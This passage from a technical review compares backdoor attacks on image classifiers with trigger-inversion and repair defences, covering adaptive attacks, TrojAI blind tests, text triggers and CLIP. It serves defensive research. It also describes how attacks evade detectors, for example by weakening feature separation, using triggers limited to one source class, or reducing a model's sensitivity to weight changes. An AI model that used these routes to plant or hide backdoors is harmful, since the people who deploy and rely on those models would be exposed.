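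The appendix adds two attacks whose triggers resemble ordinary content. A composite attack on CIFAR-10 builds its trigger from benign features of existing classes, so it challenges the assumption of distinct activations more directly than a patch does. Its ASR fell from 97.10% to 4.50% after purification and 1.88% after unlearning. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the soft mask.

The other attack uses a natural backdoor, whose trigger already occurs in the dataset's pictures. In a model that recognises 1,710 people, both defences reduced the ASR from 99.96% to below 3%. However, benign accuracy fell from 82.53% to 75.54% after purification and to 73.92% after unlearning. Removing this backdoor therefore reduced accuracy about as much as hiding one did for FeatureRE's adaptive attacker. One likely reason is that the network used some of the same features for the backdoor and for recognising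 people, but the paper doesn't test this.

### Hiding the clusters does not hide the trigger

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) introduced Adap-Blended in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*. They first confirmed that triggered and clean pictures form separate clusters under a diverse set of existing poisoning attacks. They then designed attacks that weaken the network's learned association between the trigger and the target label and make the poisoned pictures less alike. Under these attacks the clusters overlap much more, and defences that rely on separate clusters perform poorly. A backdoor therefore doesn't require separate clusters, though ordinary poisoning commonly produces them.

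The adaptive attack seems to succeed less often. In the BTI-DBF tests, Adap-Blended had an ASR of 81.46%, compared with 97.31% for an ordinary blend. The comparison is rough because the two may use different patterns, but a weaker association between trigger and label should make the trigger less reliable. Benign accuracy was slightly higher for Adap-Blended than for the ordinary blend.

The defences that Qi and colleagues set out to defeat look for a group of poisoned images that stands out in the training data. Trigger inversion instead looks for a change that must exist for the attack to work, whether or not the poisoned and clean clusters overlap.

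Xu, Liu and colleagues tested six detectors on 40 backdoored models, 20 made with one of Qi and colleagues' attacks and 20 with SSDT. They call the first attack Adap-Blend in the text but Adap-Patch in the table, so it is unclear which one they used. The table shows how many backdoored models each detector caught.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | FeatureRE | UNICORN | Repaired BTI-DBF | BAN |
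|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adap-Blend or Adap-Patch | 18 | 15 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| SSDT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

All six methods detected most of the models with Qi and colleagues' attack. Even Neural Cleanse, which does not use feature space, detected 18. FeatureRE did slightly better on this attack than on ordinary patches, where it detected 14 of 20 models in the same experiments. An attack can therefore evade a search for clusters and still be easy to find by inversion. So detecting this attack is weak evidence that an inversion method would detect an attack designed to evade that method.

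### A backdoor for one class of pictures

SSDT defeated four of the six methods completely. It combines a per-image trigger with a single source class, so the trigger sends only pictures from that class to the target label. The trigger's effect is therefore not independent of what else is in the picture. These tests used one CIFAR-10 class as the source and another as the target.

The loss of scope may not matter to the attacker. A trigger that works only on stop signs is good enough for Gu and colleagues' road-sign attacker. Wang and colleagues' argument that mixing lowers the attack success rate is weaker when the trigger doesn't need to work on every class.

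Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to SSDT's backdoor features, which they say lie close to benign features. They also write that the other methods fail, but in their table the repaired BTI-DBF detected all 20 models. BTI-DBF begins by trying to separate benign features from the rest, so it should have failed too if the features were inseparable.

The single source class offers a simpler explanation. Neural Cleanse, TABOR and UNICORN normally search for a trigger that moves images of all classes to one label, and an SSDT model need not have such a trigger. FeatureRE's published algorithm searches pairs of classes, but Xu, Liu and colleagues describe it as a method for all-to-one attacks, so they may not have run it on pairs. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, limiting IAD to one source class also sharply reduced MM-BD's detection rate.

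An experimenter could check this by training models with an ordinary patch that works on only one source class. If the four methods also missed the backdoors in these models, the SSDT result would be evidence about source classes, not mixed features. Running the same methods on every pair of classes would be a second check.

UNICORN's result also looks odd, because it flagged six of 20 clean ResNet18 models in the main experiments but none of the 20 SSDT models. If it had flagged six of the 40 models at random, all six would have been clean only about 1% of the time. The SSDT networks may have differed from the others in another way, such as how the experimenters trained them.

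It is also not obvious why the repaired BTI-DBF and BAN succeeded. Neither begins with a target label or requires a single trigger to work on every class. BTI-DBF exaggerates the suspect activations and BAN disturbs the weights, so both may activate the backdoor more strongly than the attacker's trigger does and also affect images from other classes. They would then detect SSDT well even if BTI-DBF had not recovered a trigger that works only on the source class.

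### Weak separation without an adaptive attacker

Even some ordinary backdoors have weakly separated features. BAN measures separation by the head's loss on clean pictures when it receives only the suspect activations, and a low loss means weak separation. The next table extends the earlier results for a patch on CIFAR-10 to more poisoning rates and adds the model's accuracy and ASR.

| Share of pictures poisoned | Benign accuracy | ASR | Loss from suspect activations |
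|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93.48% | 98.69% | 0.17 |
| 5% | 93.37% | 99.41% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 90.98% | 100% | 2.06 |
| 20% | 89.34% | 100% | 2.43 |
| 30% | 86.09% | 100% | 3.13 |
| 50% | 77.83% | 99.97% | 4.27 |

The head would have a loss of 0.17 if it gave the true label a probability of about 84% on every picture, and a loss of 4.27 if that probability were only 1.4%. In the table, the backdoor with the weakest separation has the highest benign accuracy, and its ASR is only about one percentage point below the maximum. Weak separation therefore does not always greatly reduce benign accuracy or ASR.

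The table shows that a backdoor can have nearly perfect attack success even when the separation BTI-DBF needs is weak, without the attacker trying to weaken it. It doesn't show that strong separation lowers accuracy, because mislabelling half of the training pictures would lower it anyway. The measure is of how distinct the activations are, not whether they are independent, so FeatureRE's assumption could hold in all six models.

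The measure was even less informative for the small network without convolutions. Its backdoored version had a loss of 2.03 from the benign activations and 2.34 from the suspect ones, compared with 1.95 and 2.29 for the clean version. The mask hardly separated benign from suspect activations in either version, yet BAN's disturbed weights sent most clean pictures to the target label in the backdoored one. The change to the weights probably caused most of those misclassifications.

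Weak separation doesn't by itself protect a patch backdoor. Neural Cleanse detected all 20 patch models in the BAN paper's ResNet18 tests, although their backdoor features were weakly separated. To evade both kinds of search, an attacker would have to combine weakly separated features with a trigger that no small patch can reproduce. The published tests include few such attacks, and SSDT is the closest.

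### What a harder test would measure

An attacker may be able to evade inversion while leaving backdoor features separable, by reducing the number of inexact triggers that also activate the backdoor. Most searches benefit from having many such triggers, as Qiao and colleagues found for patches. Xu, Liu and colleagues discuss networks whose output changes so steeply around triggered pictures that only changes close to the attacker's trigger activate the backdoor. Earlier work they cite found that this makes inversion less effective.

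BAN also has not been tested against an attack that targets its main assumption, which is that disturbing the weights pushes clean pictures towards the target label. Both attacks in its adaptive tests are designed to obscure the difference between benign and triggered pictures in feature space. BAN's perfect result shows that it works against those attacks, but an attacker who knew about BAN would presumably try to make the model less sensitive to changes in its weights.

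In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measure separation for each attack. They scored 14 attacks for orthogonality and linearity on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, tested 12 defences, and found that existing defences often failed on certain attacks. Measuring separation case by case fits the evidence better than assuming a general law, because backdoors from ordinary training often separate well at some layer, but the degree varies with the attack, the network and the number of poisoned pictures. I see no proof that an attacker must accept a fixed trade-off to reduce separation.

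A harder test would give an attacker the finished defence and enough time to try many versions of the attack. For each version, the experimenter would record benign accuracy, ASR and the degree of separation at several layers, then run the blind comparison of shifts proposed earlier. If the shift still matched after the separation had largely disappeared, the method would depend less on separation than its inventors believe. If the match failed as soon as separation fell, while the attacker kept nearly all the accuracy and ASR, the argument that evading the defence requires a substantial loss of either would be wrong for that method.

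## Whether the results carry over to repair and to blind tests

Most of the results so far come from a method's own developers, who trained the models and knew which ones had a backdoor. A defender has neither advantage, so better evidence of what a defender can expect comes from tests on another group's models and from blind tests, in which the developers hand over a finished program and never see the models.

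### FeatureRE's repair on another group's models

In the FeatureRE paper, Wang and colleagues report that flipping the masked neurons reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 96.76% to 0.26%. The average covers WaNet on three datasets and the filter and IAD attacks on CIFAR-10, but not BppAttack or the ordinary patch with a single target label. In an appendix, they report that flipping reduced the ASR to 1.15% for a label-specific patch, 1.22% for SIG and 2.62% for the clean-label attack.

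Xu and colleagues tested the flip, along with BTI-DBF's unlearning and purification, on models they had trained themselves. The table shows the remaining ASR (%) on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, in that order. Before repair, the ASR was 88.83% for the clean-label attack, which they tested only on CIFAR-10, and at least 97% for all the others.

| Attack | FeatureRE's flip | BTI-DBF unlearning | BTI-DBF purification |
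|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 35.42 / 100 / 48.82 | 1.36 / 0.04 / 7.62 | 1.23 / 1.10 / 7.90 |
| Blend | 40.50 / 100 / 99.99 | 7.92 / 0.38 / 5.42 | 1.00 / 0.48 / 1.41 |
| Clean-label | 10.49 | 4.51 | 1.11 |
| WaNet | 0.02 / 11.23 / 5.39 | 0.94 / 0.00 / 3.38 | 1.60 / 0.00 / 0.14 |
| IAD | 0.39 / 0.00 / 27.48 | 1.22 / 0.00 / 5.52 | 3.73 / 0.00 / 9.40 |
| BppAttack | 100 / 62.98 / 99.65 | 5.02 / 0.01 / 8.58 | 2.52 / 0.76 / 6.27 |

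On CIFAR-10, the flip almost eliminated the WaNet and IAD backdoors, as it had in the original paper. But the patch backdoor still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 35.42%, and the flip had no effect on BppAttack. A shortage of clean images can't explain these failures, because Xu and colleagues gave every defence 2,500 on CIFAR-10, compared with 100 in the FeatureRE paper.

The flip worked best where FeatureRE was least reliable at finding the target label. The attack success rate (ASR) after the flip was below 10% in only four of the 16 cases, all WaNet or IAD, and in those cases FeatureRE found the right label in at most 34% of trials. In the seven cases where FeatureRE found the right label in at least 82% of trials, the ASR after the flip was always above 10%.

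FeatureRE probably succeeds on WaNet and IAD because it can find the right neurons without generating pictures that activate them. Its failures on patches and blends need a different explanation. On GTSRB, the flip left the patch's ASR at 100% and lowered benign accuracy only from 97.14% to 97.09%, or about six of the 12,630 test pictures, so the flipped neurons evidently mattered little for clean or triggered pictures. For the blend, the ASR also stayed at 100%, but benign accuracy fell from 96.64% to 92.19%, so the flip damaged neurons needed to classify clean pictures without disabling the backdoor.

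Finding the target label is easier than repair, because a search can succeed by activating some of the backdoor's neurons, whereas a repair has to disable enough of them that the rest can't produce that label. When Wang and colleagues limited the mask to 1% of the layer, their WaNet model still had an ASR of 57.75% after the flip. The default limit of 5% was enough for that model but may be too low for a patch or a blend. However, the same default worked on Wang and colleagues' label-specific patch, so the way each group trained its networks probably matters too. Repeating the flip on Xu and colleagues' models with a larger mask would show how much of the failure is due to mask size.

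### What BTI-DBF's repairs cost

BTI-DBF's two defences left an ASR below 10% in all 16 cases. Unlearning lowered benign accuracy by between 0.8 and 4.2 percentage points, with an average of 2.6. Purification lowered it by between 2.5 and 5.4 points, with an average of 3.9, probably because it alters every picture. The average for FeatureRE's flip was 1.1 points. (For the clean-label attack, another table in the paper swaps the results of the two defences, so it is unclear which of them did better.)

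Both defences also worked on some harder variants of the attacks on CIFAR-10. With all-to-all backdoors, the remaining ASR was at most 2.81% after unlearning and 5.72% after purification. With a 15×15-pixel patch, which covers 22% of the image, it was 0.86% after unlearning and 4.97% after purification. Neural Cleanse could not detect a square trigger of that size on road-sign images of the same resolution.

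Losing two or three points of accuracy may be acceptable if the model certainly has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues point out that a defender who repairs a clean model loses accuracy with no benefit. Xu and colleagues repaired only backdoored models, so the loss for a clean model is unknown.

Xu and colleagues also used the purifier to detect triggered pictures. For the patch, it caught 99.01% of the triggered pictures, and 93.28% of the pictures it flagged carried the trigger. The 93.28% depends on how many test pictures carried the trigger, which they do not state. If half of them did, the method also flagged about 7% of clean pictures. At that rate, if one picture in 1,000 carried the trigger in ordinary use, there would be about 70 false alarms for every triggered picture caught.

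BTI-DBF's repairs have not always worked as well for other researchers. In Chen and colleagues' REFINE experiments, BTI-DBF's purification left an attack success rate of 61.52% for a blended trigger on CIFAR-10 and 92.17% for WaNet on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Xu and colleagues reported 1.00% and 0.14% in the most similar settings they tested.

Results for a much simpler defence differed just as widely. Shrinking and padding the pictures left WaNet with an ASR of 34.79% in the REFINE experiments, but Xu and colleagues measured 96.56%, with a benign accuracy of only 45.60%. This defence involves no search that could fail, so the models, the warps or the amount of shrinking must have differed. An ASR after repair therefore applies to a defence on one group's models, and comparing papers can be misleading even when the attack has the same name.

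### Blind tests in the TrojAI programme

The TrojAI programme ran blind tests on a far larger scale than any of these papers. Reese and colleagues describe how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained the models and kept the test sets secret. Each team uploaded its detector and all the software it needed as a single file. NIST ran the file on an isolated virtual machine without internet access, so the team could not look at the pictures or adjust the settings for a particular model. A public leaderboard showed the results, using a score suited to the task, such as AUROC for detection.

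Between June 2020 and September 2022, five rounds of the programme tested backdoor detection in image classifiers. Each round had between 100 and 288 secret test models and a separate holdout set of the same size. About half of all the programme's models had a backdoor. If a detector's true accuracy is 90%, its measured accuracy on 288 models will usually be within about 3.5 percentage points of 90%. With 40 models, the number many papers use, the margin is about 9 points.

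Most of the image triggers that Reese and colleagues describe are coloured polygons, but some are Instagram filters. Some triggers worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour, and a model could have up to four of them. The NIST team also put polygons on pictures of other classes and kept the true labels, so that the network could not treat the polygon itself as evidence for a class. A similar step roughly halved the detection rate in one of Yang and colleagues' tests. Many of the programme's polygons were therefore harder to find than the patches in most papers. Its results are much weaker evidence about warps, quantisation and generated per-image patterns, which are not among the triggers described.

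Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially the later ones, which had larger models. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, is faster but worked best on small models. This ranking covers language and other tasks as well as images, and it doesn't show how accurate inversion was on a given kind of trigger.

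False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Detectors often reacted to a model's ordinary mistakes or to adversarial perturbations, so teams had to add filters to reject them. The problem may be worse outside the programme, because the NIST team trained its models to be accurate and to resist adversarial perturbations. An ordinary clean model is likely to have more weaknesses that a flexible search can mistake for a backdoor.

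The teams also had advantages that most defenders lack. NIST released a training set for each round, with about 1,000 models in each of the first four, so a team could tune its detector on models made the same way as the secret ones. Someone who has downloaded a single classifier has no such collection, so they must rely on default settings, which failed for both FeatureRE and UNICORN in the BAN experiments. Teams could also submit several times and keep the version that scored best on the test set, though NIST limited how often they could submit, and the holdout set can be used to check for overfitting.

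The programme held a separate image round for repair in 2024, with 24 test models. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is still an unsolved problem.

### Object detection and text are different tests

Success in TrojAI's other rounds is weak evidence about image classifiers. An object detector draws boxes around objects in a picture, and a trigger can make it delete a box, add one, move one or change its label. In one example, a patch on a zebra makes the network miss that zebra but still find the others. A search for a change that makes a classifier give every picture the same target label would not find this backdoor, because the trigger has no target label.

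Inversion methods need a different kind of search for text because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed in the small steps that gradient descent takes. The programme's text triggers were all words or short phrases, and none changed a whole passage the way a filter changes a whole picture.

Some text backdoors were also easy to find for reasons that have no parallel in images. In one round, the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" had appeared so often in a language model's training data that the model completed it from the first word alone. The evaluation team then changed how it made the backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that detection techniques that work in one domain often fail in another, and that traditional techniques are computationally infeasible for large language models.

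### Running time

BTI-DBF took about 60 seconds to invert a trigger on a CIFAR-10 model, using one graphics card. Xu and colleagues found it more than 20 times as fast as UNICORN and more than three times as fast as the next fastest method, Tao and colleagues' maskless search. UNICORN is slow partly because it trains two U-Nets. In its developers' test, it took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. A repair with BTI-DBF takes considerably longer than a single inversion, because both of its defences repeat the inversion five times and train the model or a purifier each time.

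Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN search label by label, so their running time grows with the number of classes. FeatureRE took two and a half hours on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, about 17 times as long as on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes and much smaller images. That is 45 seconds per target label, but less than a quarter of a second for each of the 39,800 ordered pairs of classes, far too short for the 400 rounds the algorithm allows. Wang and colleagues therefore probably either timed a search for all-to-one backdoors or used a scheduler that dropped most pairs almost immediately. A thorough search for label-specific backdoors would take much longer.

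BTI-DBF's single search also takes longer on larger pictures. In the BAN experiments, it took about 76 times as long on the ImageNet subset as on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many pixels, and a defender who uses 5% of the training set may also have more pictures to process.

### How many clean pictures a defender needs

FeatureRE needs ten clean pictures per class for detection but fewer for repair. With five per class, the flip reduced WaNet's ASR to 0.08%. BTI-DBF used 250 per class on CIFAR-10 and 25 per class on the 100-class ImageNet subset.

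The amount of data also affects which method looks best. NAD, which repairs a model by fine-tuning, left WaNet with an ASR of 27.52% in Wang and colleagues' tests, where it had 100 pictures (ten per class), and 6.94% in Xu and colleagues' tests, where it had 2,500. The two tests used different models, but fine-tuning generally benefits from more data, so a comparison with so few pictures favours a method that doesn't retrain the network, such as FeatureRE's flip.

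Xu and colleagues acknowledge that BTI-DBF needs clean pictures and access to the network's inner layers. A customer who can only send pictures to somebody else's model and read the answers therefore can't use it. Nor can they use FeatureRE or UNICORN, which also rely on the inner activations.

### Small pictures and small networks

Most of these experiments use ResNet18 and the 32 by 32 pixel colour images of CIFAR-10 or GTSRB. Each image has 3,072 values, compared with 150,528 for a 224 by 224 colour image, so a search on larger images has far more ways to fool a clean model. The tests on ImageNet subsets partly address this, but FeatureRE's results there are based on only a few models per attack.

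Changing the network seems to matter less, at least among small ones. FeatureRE's detection accuracy was between 80% and 100% for seven attacks on five convolutional designs, and was lowest for label-specific and clean-label backdoors. Xu and colleagues repaired CIFAR-10 models with two other convolutional designs, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, which left an ASR of at most 7.80%.

Xu and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into small squares and learns how they relate. The ASR after repair was between 1.07% and 6.57% for five attacks, and BTI-DBF found the right target label in 88% to 100% of trials. This suggests that the method does not depend on convolution, although they do not say where they split a network that has no last convolutional layer. They trained the transformer from scratch on CIFAR-10, and its benign accuracy was only 81% to 87%. In practice,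 people usually start from a transformer that someone else has trained on a much larger dataset, and the backdoor may behave differently in such a model.

Their largest test used all 1,000 classes of ImageNet and a pretrained ResNet-18, which they fine-tuned to add a patch or WaNet backdoor. Unlearning reduced the ASR to 4.16% for the patch and 2.84% for WaNet, and purification reduced it to 3.57% and 1.05%. Benign accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. However, the backdoored models started with a benign accuracy of about 60%, roughly ten points below a standard pretrained ResNet-18, so a user might have become suspicious before running any defence. The test also left out IAD and BppAttack, which were harder to repair than WaNet on the 100-class subset.

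*InverTune* (2025) extends inversion to CLIP, the large pretrained model that matches pictures with text. CLIP has no fixed list of labels, so a defender can't simply run one search per label. The method instead computes a single adversarial perturbation that makes the model misclassify pictures in general. It takes as the target the label y with the largest value of

P_adv(y) − P_clean(y),

where the two terms are the shares of pictures that receive label y with and without the perturbation. If "mushroom" rises from 1% of the predictions to 40% and no other label rises as much, "mushroom" becomes the suspected target. The defender still has to supply the candidate labels, and the attacker's target has to be among them.

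InverTune then inverts a trigger for that label and fine-tunes the neurons that respond most strongly to that trigger. The paper reports that this reduced the ASR of BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, from 98.36% to 0.49%. The average reduction over six attacks was 89.88% for classifying ImageNet pictures and 97.58% for matching pictures with captions. The default image network is a ResNet-50, and the experiments also cover two vision transformers.

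These results show that inversion can help repair a large pretrained model, but InverTune searches for a fixed mask and pattern in the pixels, as Neural Cleanse does. Testing FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF on CLIP models with warping or IAD backdoors would show whether their wider searches still help at this scale.
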